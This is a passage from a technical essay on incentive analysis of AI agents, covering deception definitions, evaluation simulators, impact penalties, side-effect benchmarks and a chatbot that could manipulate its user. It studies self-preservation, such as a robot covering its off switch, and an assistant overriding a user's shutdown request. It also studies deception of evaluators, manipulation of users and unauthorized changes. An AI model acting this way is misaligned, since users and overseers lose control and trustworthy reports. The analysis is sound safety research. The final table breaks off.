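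The commander's best policy is to always defend, and the enemy's is to attack only if he retreats. The commander then gets 3 when he is strong and 2 when he is weak, or 2.9 on average. If he followed the honest policy of retreating when weak, the enemy would attack, and he would get 1 when weak and 2.8 on average. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3, which is more than 2.9, so the commander intends the enemy to hold back. When he is weak, the enemy acts as it would if it had observed that he was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed his weakness, so it falsely believes that he is strong. The commander defends whatever his strength, so by the behavioural definition he doesn't believe that he is strong. He therefore deceives the enemy whenever he is weak.

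By the same definition, he doesn't believe that he is weak either, although he has seen that he is. So the definition counts an agent as deceptive if it acts either against what it believes or without regard to the truth. A principal would probably want this. But to apply the definition, she must know both parties' policies and how each would respond to different information, none of which is in the diagram.

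A diagram can still rule out deception. If no path runs from the report through the target's decision to the agent's utility, the agent can't intend to influence that decision. Sahbane and colleagues removed this path by training agents with a path-specific objective. This prevented deception in the war game, where the commander still had his own reasons to retreat when weak. In the betting game, the adviser learned nothing because influencing the bet was its only way to gain anything, so removing the path prevented honest advice as well as deception.

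Their alternative, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, the program checks every setting of the game for deception and adopts the new policy only if it finds none. In both games this produced the best honest policy. But the games are tiny, the target's policy was fixed, and checking every setting may be infeasible in larger problems.

### Answers the evaluator would accept

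A check for deception also requires somebody to know which propositions are false. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask what happens when the developers of an AI system can't observe the truth about the questions they put to it. They distinguish two properties of an answer. It is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world, $M^A$. In symbols, after observing $\mathbf{o}$, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if

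$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{o}) \geq \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat y \mid \mathbf{o})$

for every alternative $\hat y$. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken signal is honest but not truthful.

Developers who can't inspect a system's beliefs can't reward its honesty directly, so they might reward true answers instead. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is a good substitute when the system is capable enough and its observations are enough to settle the answer, because its honest policies are then exactly its truthful ones. But the developers reward the answers their evaluator judges to be true.

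Suppose a system labels programs as correct or faulty, and an engineer scores its labels. Among 100 training programs, 5 contain a kind of bug that the system can recognise but the engineer always misses. Truthful labels would match the engineer's on 95 programs, but the system could match all 100 by predicting the engineer's verdicts, which would make it what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like these during training, every agent with an optimal training score is dishonest. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect.

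The impossibility theorem concerns the better case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose the developers remove the 5 programs. Let $D$ be the system's label, $Y$ the truth and $E$ the engineer's verdict, and consider two utility functions, one that equals 1 when $D = Y$ and one that equals 1 when $D = E$. $Y$ and $E$ agree on the remaining 95 programs, so the same policies are optimal for both functions. A training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that are optimal in training may therefore produce either the honest system or the evaluation simulator. The two systems behave differently only later, on programs that fool the engineer. The same thing happened in CoinRun, where training gave no more reward for pursuing the coin than for pursuing the end of the level.

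The theorem shows that a dishonest system may result, but not how likely that is. It depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, so it doesn't cover a method that examines the system's internals or happens to favour one kind of system over the other, although such a method might favour the wrong kind. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes. Two of their other results, the one about learnable mistakes and the one that equates honesty with truthfulness, have a restriction that the impossibility theorem doesn't, which is that the answer must affect nothing except its own score. This excludes most advisers, because their answers change what people do.

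When an answer affects only its score, the honest system and the simulator can have an ICI only on that score, so this is the only incentive the test can compare. The simulator also isn't deceptive in the causal sense. The engineer reaches his verdict independently of the label, so a system that repeats his mistake hasn't caused it.

### Putting signs on the arrows

Epidemiologists have a similar problem. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to common pitfalls, points out that the arrows in an ordinary diagram don't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so a researcher can't tell from them whether a bias makes her estimate too high or too low. One remedy is to mark each arrow with a plus or a minus.

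Wellman (1987), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Qualitative Influences*, worked out what such a mark should mean. $A$ has a positive influence on $B$ if raising $A$ makes high values of $B$ at least as likely, wherever one draws the line between high and low. In symbols, for any $a' > a$ and every threshold $b$,

$\Pr(B \geq b \mid a', \mathbf{c}) \geq \Pr(B \geq b \mid a, \mathbf{c})$.

This must hold in every context $\mathbf{c}$, that is, for all values of the other inputs to $B$. A negative influence reverses the inequality. *Graphical inference in qualitative probabilistic networks* (Wellman, 1990) treats networks of such signs as abstractions of influence diagrams that constrain the direction of influences instead of specifying numbers. *Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) gives formal rules for signs on causal diagrams, where raising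 $A$ means intervening on it.

The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, and a path with an unsigned arrow has no sign. For the carer, the arrows from dose to health and from health to the carer's utility are both positive. For the saboteur, the arrow from health to its own utility is negative. The arrow from health to the patient's utility is positive in both cases. A principal who required the arrows from health to the agent's utility and to the patient's utility to have the same sign would accept the carer and reject the saboteur.

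In the recommender example, the arrow from opinion to clicks is positive because polarisation never lowers clicks. The direct arrow from posts to clicks has no sign, because political posts lower clicks from 4 to 3 if the user's opinion is unmoved and raise them from 4 to 6 if the user is polarised.

If an arrow's sign meant only that $A$ raises or lowers $B$ on average, the signs along a path couldn't be combined to give the sign of the overall effect. Suppose untreated patients all have a blood count of 2. A drug raises it to 6 in half of them and lowers it to 0 in the other half, so the average rises to 3. Patients survive if their count is at least 1. A higher count never harms survival, yet the drug cuts survival from 100% to 50%. Under Wellman's definition, the arrow from drug to count has no sign, because the drug makes a count of at least 1 less likely and a count of at least 3 more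 likely. *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) also gives counterexamples showing that its results fail under weaker conditions.

The drug example also shows that matching signs on the two utilities isn't enough. If an agent's utility is the blood count and the patient's is her survival, both rise with the count, but the agent gives her the drug. The arrow from the decision needs a sign as well. Suppose the decision affects both utilities only through a single variable, all the arrows have signs, and the agent's utility and the principal's depend on that variable in the same direction. Then raising the decision either never lowers either expected utility or never raises either one, so the same extreme decision is best for both. The agent chooses it unless it is indifferent between that decision and another.

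With more than one path, the signs can conflict. Keeping the money raises the client's savings and lowers her health, and she values both, so the signs don't show whether she gains or loses overall. In *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Wellman (1986) accepts that conclusions from signs are much weaker than those from complete probabilities, but argues that they can still identify trade-offs and eliminate obviously inferior plans. In our example, the signs would be enough to reject a plan that secured neither health nor savings, but choosing between the two requires knowing how much weight she gives each.

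### The size of the effect

A principal who knows the functions can measure the influence instead of just asking whether it exists. As Carey notes, an ICI concerns what statisticians call a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect on utility that runs through a particular variable. The definition of an ICI requires only that this effect differ from zero. The principal can calculate its size, and she can do so for her own utility:

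$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_P] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[(U_P)_{X_d}]$.

This is what she gains or loses from $X$ taking its value under the agent's policy instead of the value it would have had under the alternative decision $d$. The table compares each agent's choice with the other available option.

| Agent | Variable | Effect on the agent's utility | Effect on the principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
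| Carer | Health | +1 | +1 |
| Saboteur | Health | +1 | −1 |
| Budget manager | Health | −1 | −10 |
| Budget manager | Savings | +10 | +1 |

The saboteur benefits as much from its effect through health as the carer does, so only the last column shows that anything is wrong. For the budget manager, the signs in the last two columns agree for both variables, but the client still loses 9 overall because the manager gives up the 10 she would have had from health to gain her 1 in savings.

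In more complicated cases, the size depends on the starting decision. When the recommender shows political posts, their effect on opinion is worth 3 clicks. If it showed apolitical posts and the user became polarised anyway, the change in opinion would be worth nothing.

To calculate these effects, the principal must know the functions and probabilities as well as the diagram, quantify her own utility, and choose a decision for comparison. With that information, she could calculate her expected utility under the agent's policy directly. Carey similarly says that, given abundant experiments, one might compute safety and fairness properties directly, without needing incentive concepts. The indirect effects would still help a principal who already knows that she is losing utility and wants to know which variable is responsible.

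### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Another approach is to measure how strongly the agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given utility function. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does.

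To calculate it, one first works out how an agent with utility $U$ would behave at each level of competence. For every expected utility an agent could attain, one takes the most random policy that attains it, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent. For a single decision, these policies have the form

$\pi_\beta(d \mid \mathbf{o}) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, \mathbf{o}])$.

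When $\beta$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. One then finds the $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's actual policy $\pi$, and compares that prediction with random guessing among the $n$ options:

$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \mathbf{o}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%. The model's average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest score possible with two options.

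Like the diagram, MEG does not distinguish between raising a utility and lowering it. $\beta$ can be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. Measured against the patient's utility, the carer and the saboteur both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest making the score negative if the policy does worse than random choice. The saboteur's score then becomes −0.69, and so does the budget manager's when measured against the client's utility.

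The corrected score still measures how strong the evidence is that an agent is working for or against its principal, not how much the principal loses. MacDermott and colleagues designed it so that rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score, since the scale is usually arbitrary. If the client valued health at 10 and savings at 9.99, a manager that always chose savings would still score −0.69.

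Ignoring direction can be useful when a principal suspects that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. She can take the highest score over all utility functions that depend on those preferences. A high score would mean that the recommender behaves as if it had some goal for those preferences.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small gridworld where an agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. As they made the agent's policy more random, the score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent was still optimal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent aimed for it.

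The measure doesn't require a full causal model, but whoever uses it must be able to run different policies in the environment and must choose which variables to look at. If those variables include the agent's own actions, any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model by the text it produces would tell us little. An agent that pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score. The score also reflects only the situations the agent meets, so two policies that differ only in their opening move can score very differently if that move leads them to different situations.

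### How often a permitted incentive is present

A principal who has only the diagram cannot use any of these measures to judge how much to worry when it permits an incentive she dislikes. Carey lists this as an open question and suggests that an answer might come from an argument like Christopher Meek's 1995 argument that variables that are not d-separated are almost always dependent. The only figures so far come from the random models of Ashurst and colleagues, where an incentive to widen the gap between two groups had an appreciable effect in about a fifth of the cases where the diagram permitted it.

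These two pieces of evidence don't necessarily conflict. Ashurst and colleagues ignored very small changes in the gap, whereas a theorem like Meek's would apply to any difference from zero. If such a theorem held for ICIs, almost every permitted incentive would be present, and the strength of each would matter even more. The theorem might also be uninformative about carefully designed systems. The counterfactual oracle, for example, has no incentive to influence the world because its designer chose the rewards to prevent it, and a randomly drawn model would almost never have such rewards.

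## Damage to things the agent has no incentive to touch

The carer and the saboteur both had a reason to influence the patient's health, but an agent can also harm its principal through something it has no reason to influence. Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a large house, and its utility is the number it delivers. The short route lets it deliver one more parcel than the long route, but a vase stands in the way, and the robot will break it. The principal values the vase as much as five parcels.

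| Route | Parcels | Vase | Robot's utility | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | Broken | 10 | 10 |
| Long | 9 | Intact | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |

The robot takes the short route, which lowers the principal's utility by 4. It has an ICI on parcels, because the short route would be worth only 9 if it delivered as few parcels as the long one. It has no ICI on the vase, because no path leads from the vase to its utility. Parcels are a direct input to the principal's utility, so the robot passes the incentive test on both the strict and the loose reading. Comparing the signs of the arrows doesn't reveal the problem either, since the robot and the principal both want more parcels. Like Bob with Alice's car, the robot doesn't intend the damage.

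### Impact incentives

Carey defines the impact incentive to cover influence of this kind. The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as staying in the depot. It also needs a function $\delta$ that measures the distance between two values of a variable, and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$\mathbb{E}[\delta(X_{\pi^*}, X_{\pi'})] > c$.

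$X_{\pi^*}$ and $X_{\pi'}$ are the values of $X$ under the two policies, given the same exogenous values. Utility matters here only because it determines which policies are optimal.

Let the vase be 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is broken, $\delta$ be the absolute difference, and $c$ be 0.5. The vase is 1 if the robot stays in the depot and 0 under its optimal policy. The distance is 1, which exceeds $c$, so there is an impact incentive on the vase. The result depends on the baseline. If we compared the robot with a careless courier who always takes the short route, the distance would be 0 and there would be no impact incentive.

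A diagram permits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if $X$ and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. To prove that the criterion is sound, suppose first that $X$ is not downstream. Then no policy changes $X$, and the distance is always 0. If instead no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is 0. To prove completeness, let the decision be 0 or 1 and copy its value along one path to $X$ and another to the utility, with everything else constant. The only optimal choice is 1, which sets $X$ to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 sets $X$ to 0. The distance is therefore positive, and we can pick a threshold below it.

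An ICI on $X$ requires a path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, so both $X$ and that utility node must be downstream of the decision. Every diagram that permits an ICI on a variable therefore also permits an impact incentive on it. The reverse is not true, since the robot's diagram permits an impact incentive on the vase but not an ICI. In a particular model, though, an ICI can occur without an impact incentive. Suppose the robot can park in either of two bays, its permit automatically shows the bay it chose, and its utility is 1 if the permit matches its bay and 0 otherwise. There is an ICI on the permit, because a permit for the other bay would reduce the robot's utility to 0. There is no impact incentive, because both bays are equally good and every policy is therefore optimal, including whichever one we choose as the baseline.

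The wider criterion is also much less reassuring, because if an agent can affect its utility at all, the diagram permits an impact incentive on everything else it can affect. For our robot, that includes every object it might bump into.

### Charging the robot for changes

An impact measure gives the agent a reason to avoid side effects by subtracting a penalty for them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the new objective as

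$U = u - \mu R$,

where $u$ is the original goal, $R$ measures the agent's impact, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose we charge the robot 3 for breaking the vase. The short route is now worth $10 - 3 = 7$ and the long route is still worth 9, so the robot takes the long route and the principal gets 14. Any charge above 1 would be enough.

The same penalty would not protect the vase if the short route let the robot deliver four more parcels instead of one. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore recommend a bounded $u$ whose maximum is fairly easy to approach, so that the agent can't gain enough to justify a large impact. If our robot earned nothing for parcels beyond the ninth, even a tiny penalty would protect the vase.

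A designer who knows about the vase can directly penalize damage to it. Impact measures should also protect things the designer hasn't thought of. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a powerful AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, and that the list of exceptions in its instructions would have to grow with its power. One of their proposals is to describe the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these variables' values.

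A penalty on all change also penalizes the changes we want. Suppose each delivered parcel counts as one change, and so does the broken vase. The short route is then worth $10 - 11\mu$, the long route $9 - 9\mu$, and staying in the depot 0. The robot breaks the vase if $\mu$ is below 0.5, takes the long route, as we want, if $\mu$ is between 0.5 and 1, and does nothing if $\mu$ is above 1. If the long route also leaves three footprints, and each counts as a change, that route is worth $9 - 12\mu$. This is less than the short route whatever $\mu$ is, so the robot either breaks the vase or stays in the depot.

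The measure should therefore treat a broken vase as worse than a footprint without anyone having to mention either. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, do this by measuring lost options. Footprints can wash away, but nobody can get back to a world with an intact vase. Let $R(s; x)$ say how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from state $s$, from 0 for impossible to 1. The distance between the present state $s$ and the baseline state $s'$ is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

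$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0)$.

An earlier approach based the penalty only on whether the agent could still reach the baseline state. Breaking one vase therefore brought the maximum penalty, and the agent had no further incentive to spare the rest. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each broken vase, but the increases soon become tiny. Suppose a room contains 100 vases that nobody can mend, and each state specifies which ones are intact. Breaking one vase makes half of all the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback, but this requires some of the work that the measure was supposed to avoid.

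Choosing the penalty's weight, $\mu$, is also difficult. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that a single step might take the AI from inaction to dangerous action, and that there may be no safe setting. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It builds on attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises actions for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

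Some tasks require a large impact, such as deflecting an asteroid with a laser. For this task, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs, each of which cares only about worlds where the other is switched off. One supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other supplies the vertical. In the worlds each AI cares about, the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so the AI's own contribution counts as low impact. Both AIs are in fact on, and the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

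### An incentive to guard the vase

The penalty also creates an ICI on the vase, where there was none before. With a penalty of 3 for the vase, the robot takes the long route and gets 9. If it took the long route but the vase ended up as the short route would leave it, the robot would get 6. As Carey points out, an agent with an impact measure will try to control the variable to keep it close to its baseline value.

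This can put the robot in conflict with its principal. Suppose she has sold the vase, and the buyer is coming to collect it. The robot loses 3 if the vase is no longer where it was at the start of the day, and it can hide the vase by giving up one delivery. Hiding it is worth $9 - 1 = 8$, and letting the buyer take it is worth $9 - 3 = 6$, so the robot hides it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In one of their simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. With relative reachability measured from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, although this didn't help with its task.

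We could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing all day. The buyer would then have taken the vase, so the robot gets no penalty for letting it go and a penalty of 3 for hiding it. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise destroy it. Because the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

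Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Since the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, it gains nothing by reversing the rescue. The calculation also has to simulate what happens afterwards, or the agent could put a vase on the belt and escape the penalty because the vase would still be intact a moment later.

Relative reachability with this baseline worked well in all three small environments where the researchers tested it. However, they tuned the penalty's weight separately in each environment, using a score for the designer's true preferences that the agent couldn't see. A designer who has overlooked a vase can't tune a penalty to protect it. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it would be disastrous. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel wouldn't be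 penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Leaving a variable alone or protecting it

A path-specific objective, which ignores a decision's effects along chosen paths, removes an agent's incentive to influence something but does not protect that thing. It would not make the vase any safer, because the robot's score never depended on the vase.

Carey recommends path-specific objectives where deliberate manipulation is the problem and other changes are acceptable. For example, the designer of a recommender may be glad for users to discover new interests, as long as the recommender isn't steering them. An impact measure would penalise these changes too. It is the better choice when the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any departure from it, whoever causes it. Carey's example is a platform on which political activists post extremist material. A recommender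 with no incentive to change opinions might pass the material on, while one with a suitable impact measure would suppress it. The measure's baseline must be the opinions users would hold without the activists' influence, or the penalty would not count the damage.

An impact measure is clearly better for the vase, because we know we want it intact and an ordinary delivery round can break it. The choice is harder for political opinions, because an agent with an incentive to protect them has a reason to manage what people think.

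Both methods may require knowing what would have happened to the same user under another policy, which nobody can observe. Carey notes that an impact measure can avoid this by comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, which experiments can reveal. This comparison can miss changes in individual users. If a recommender polarises one user and calms another, the distribution may stay the same.

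### Side effects in office work

Recent tests have found that language models make many unrequested changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks in simulated email, calendar and ticket systems. In one task, a user asks the model to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model should not also comment on the linked internal ticket. A program compared every change a model made with a list of the changes the user had authorized.

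The models made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. The rate among runs that met the user's goal was 12.8%, but this includes ambiguous requests, which had no goal that the models could fail to meet. On the other 156 tasks, that rate was 4.1%. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite instructions to ask. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which met the goal in 86% of runs, to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, which met it in 91%. Task success is therefore a poor indicator of side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies the same problem in coding agents, which may complete a harmless task while deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. It warns that the apparent success may keep users from noticing the damage.

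These results don't establish that the models had impact incentives. The robot breaks the vase because the short route helps it deliver parcels, but commenting on an extra ticket doesn't help a model answer an email. Many of the unauthorized changes may come from misunderstandings that a more capable model would avoid, whereas a more capable delivery robot would break the vase more reliably. The benchmark also counts breaches of permission without weighing their harm, so a stray comment counts as much as a wrongly cancelled meeting.

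### Requiring the agent to care about everything

The robot passed the incentive test because its ICIs fell only on variables its principal values. We could require them to fall on all of those variables as well, except the ones the agent can't affect. Leaving aside the utility nodes themselves, the stronger test is

$\mathrm{Val}(U_P) \cap \mathrm{Desc}(D) \subseteq \mathrm{ICI}(M) \subseteq \mathrm{Val}(U_P)$,

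where $\mathrm{Desc}(D)$ is the set of nodes downstream of the decision. On the strict reading, the original robot now fails because it has no ICI on the vase, and the robot that pays 3 for breaking it passes.

But a robot that loses only 0.5 for breaking the vase also passes. It still takes the short route, which is worth 9.5, and it has an ICI on the vase because an intact vase would raise the route's value to 10. A robot that earns a bonus for breaking the vase passes too. The designer must therefore include each concern and give it the right direction and weight.

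The stronger test also rejects some agents that do no harm. If the long route delivered more parcels than the short one, the original robot would take the long route and leave the vase intact, but would still fail for lack of an ICI. The repaired recommender also fails if its principal cares about her users' opinions, because the repair removed its ICI on them. To avoid this, she would have to divide the things she values into those the agent should protect and those it should leave alone. A diagram can rule out an ICI but can't confirm one, so it can't show that an agent passes the test.

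Even then, the designer would have to know everything the principal values that the agent could affect. If each of $n$ objects is equally likely to be precious or worthless, specifying which are precious takes $n$ bits. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent scored only on outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. Under these conditions, nearly all outcomes are worth far less than the present one, and optimizing an unrelated objective usually leads to one of these worse outcomes. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results. For example, a robot that can't leave the corridor needs information only about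 what is in the corridor.

General impact measures are meant to make the list unnecessary. An Alignment Forum page on *low impact* expresses the hope that minimising side effects is a much simpler idea than avoiding bad ones, but acknowledges that critics rejected most of Armstrong's early proposals. A general penalty also gives the agent ICIs on things the principal doesn't value, as well as on things she does. Suppose the penalty is 3 for breaking the vase and 0.2 for disturbing the gravel on the long route. The robot takes the long route, which is worth 8.8, and has an ICI on the gravel because leaving it undisturbed would raise this to 9. The principal doesn't care about gravel, so the robot fails both the original test and the stronger one, although it delivers nine parcels and leaves her vase intact.

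## An assistant that shares its user's utility and still has reason to steer her

An agent can fail the incentive test even when it has exactly the same utility as its principal, which the delivery robot did not. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a future chatbot that can influence whether its user asks it to shut down. Its designers trained it to maximise the time she spends talking to it. We can instead give it her utility and see which incentives remain.

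Let $L$ be 1 if the user wants to go on talking and 0 if she doesn't, with equal probability. The assistant can't observe $L$. It first decides whether to manipulate her ($M = 1$) or leave her alone ($M = 0$). She then makes a request $H$, where 1 tells the assistant to continue and 0 tells it to shut down:

$H = M \oplus L$.

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or". If the assistant leaves her alone, she asks for what she wants, and if it manipulates her, she asks for the opposite. The assistant sees the request and either stays on ($S = 1$) or shuts down ($S = 0$). Her utility, and the assistant's, is

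$U = S(2L - 1)$.

She gets 1 if the assistant stays on when she wants to talk, −1 if it stays on when she doesn't, and 0 if it shuts down. The table shows the expected utility of every policy that doesn't randomise.

| What the assistant does with the request | It left her alone | It manipulated her |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys it | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Does the opposite | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stays on regardless | 0 | 0 |
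| Shuts down regardless | 0 | 0 |

Carey and Everitt call the two best policies "respect-obey" and "manipulate-invert". Under the first, the user asks for what she wants and gets it. Under the second, she asks for the opposite of what she wants, and the assistant does the opposite of what she asks. Either way, the assistant stays on exactly when she wants to talk, which gives a utility of 1 in half of cases and 0 in the rest. Even an assistant that could observe $L$ would do no better, so sharing her utility gives the assistant no reason to prefer either policy.

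Both policies give the assistant an ICI on the request. To check this for the first decision, we hold fixed the rule the assistant will use at the second. Suppose the respectful assistant leaves the user alone, but her request is what it would have been if the assistant had manipulated her. The assistant obeys, so it stays on only when she doesn't want to talk, and expected utility falls from 1/2 to −1/2. If the manipulator's user asks for what she wants, the manipulator does the opposite, and expected utility falls by the same amount. An assistant that chose between the two policies at random would lose just as much, so the ICI is present under every optimal policy.

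An ICI on the request therefore doesn't imply that the assistant will distort it. The respectful assistant has this incentive because it relies on the request being accurate, and it keeps the request accurate by leaving the user alone.

### Condemned on one reading and cleared on the other

The inputs to the user's utility are $S$ and $L$. Her request affects her utility only through the assistant's decision to stay on. On the strict reading, she doesn't value the request, so the assistant fails the incentive test even though it has exactly the right goal. On the loose reading, she values everything upstream of her utility, including the request, so the assistant passes, but so does the manipulator.

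An agent that shares its principal's utility function passes the loose test in every model, because every variable on which it has an ICI is upstream of that shared utility. The strict test is hard to pass because it fails any agent with an ICI on a means to what the principal values, however ordinary the means.

The respectful assistant's policy and the manipulator's policy are both optimal in the same model. An ICI is a property of the model, so a test based only on ICIs cannot distinguish the two policies, even with a better list of valued variables.

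The intention test from the section on the arsonist can distinguish the respectful assistant from the manipulator. We compare each assistant with one that makes the other choice at the first decision and then uses the same rule. By this test, the respectful assistant intends the user to ask for what she wants, and the manipulator intends her to ask for the opposite. But the test favours the respectful assistant only if the user wants her requests to express her wishes, and $S(2L - 1)$ does not include that preference.

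### Staying on to fetch the coffee

The same dilemma arises for things that almost any agent needs to achieve its goals. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a robot is likely to have self-preservation as an instrumental goal even if nobody designs it to want to survive. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it's dead. Researchers call such instrumental goals convergent because agents with very different final goals would share them. Carey treats survival and access to computing power as examples of ICIs that a designer may not want.

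Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 1 to both a robot and its owner. Unless the robot first fits a cover over its off switch, there is a one in ten chance that somebody will knock the switch by accident before the robot delivers the coffee. The robot's expected utility is therefore 1 if it fits the cover and 0.9 if it doesn't. If it fitted the cover but its chance of staying on remained at 90%, its expected utility would still be 0.9. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on whether it keeps running.

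The robot may also have ICIs on its battery, on the money it carries to the café, and on its owner's belief that the coffee has arrived, since she won't drink it otherwise. If all she values is drinking coffee, none of these is a direct input to her utility, so the robot fails the strict test on all three, though it passes the loose test on each.

A robot sent to fetch poison would have the same incentives, so convergent goals are poor evidence of what an agent is ultimately trying to do. For instance, if the dose had to be given or withheld every day, the carer and the saboteur from the section on opposite effects would both need to keep running, and a principal would learn almost nothing about which one she has from its incentive to stay on.

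She could instead list variables on which the agent must have no ICI, as we did for the recommender. Her beliefs would be an obvious candidate, but a robot with no incentive to influence them has no reason to tell her that the coffee is ready, like the adviser in the betting game.

### When the goals match

One could argue that all these incentives are harmless if the agent shares its principal's utility. By definition, an optimal agent then gives her the highest expected utility any policy could. If it gathers money, protects its off switch or changes her mind, it does so because she gains on balance. Objecting to its incentives would be like objecting to the lecturer who raises attendance because the department wants good results.

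The argument is valid, but it assumes that the utility function includes everything the principal cares about. She may care about how the agent influences her as well as about the outcome. Suppose seeing a doctor is worth 10 to a user, and her assistant maximizes that value. If it describes her symptoms honestly, she goes 60% of the time, and if it exaggerates them, she goes 90% of the time. Honesty has an expected value of 6 and exaggeration 9, so the assistant exaggerates. But if being misled lowers her utility by 5, exaggeration is worth only 4 to her, and she would have preferred honesty.

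Carey and Everitt show how much this can matter in the chatbot example. They suppose the user's values change so that she only wants the assistant to obey her. The manipulator always does the opposite of what she asks, so her expected utility is now −1, whereas shutting down would have given her 0.

A defender could reply that an assistant which ignores these costs never shared her utility in the first place. That seems right, and we can repair the chatbot's utility accordingly by subtracting a cost $c > 0$ for manipulation:

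$U = S(2L - 1) - cM$.

Respect-obey is still worth 1/2, but manipulate-invert is now worth $1/2 - c$, so any $c > 0$ breaks the tie in favour of the respectful assistant. The assistant still has an ICI on the request, because changing the request alone would lower its utility from 1/2 to −1/2, as before. So the strict test fails an assistant that behaves well and has the right goal, including her dislike of manipulation. The loose test passes this assistant, but it also passed the one that was indifferent to manipulating her.

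### Overruling a user who is sometimes wrong

The argument from matching goals also assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. If they are wrong, sharing the principal's utility doesn't guarantee her a good result.

Suppose the assistant never manipulates the user, but she makes mistakes. She asks for the opposite of what she wants 20% of the time. The assistant knows this, and it also believes, before hearing from her, that there is a 90% chance that she wants to talk. Now she asks it to shut down. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she wants to talk is

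$\dfrac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \dfrac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$.

Staying on is therefore worth about $0.69 - 0.31 = 0.38$ to the assistant, and shutting down is worth 0. It overrides her request to shut down because it believes staying on is better for her. It also stays on when she asks it to continue, so her requests no longer affect what it does.

The table compares this policy with one that obeys every request.

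| True chance that she wants to talk | Obeying every request | Staying on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
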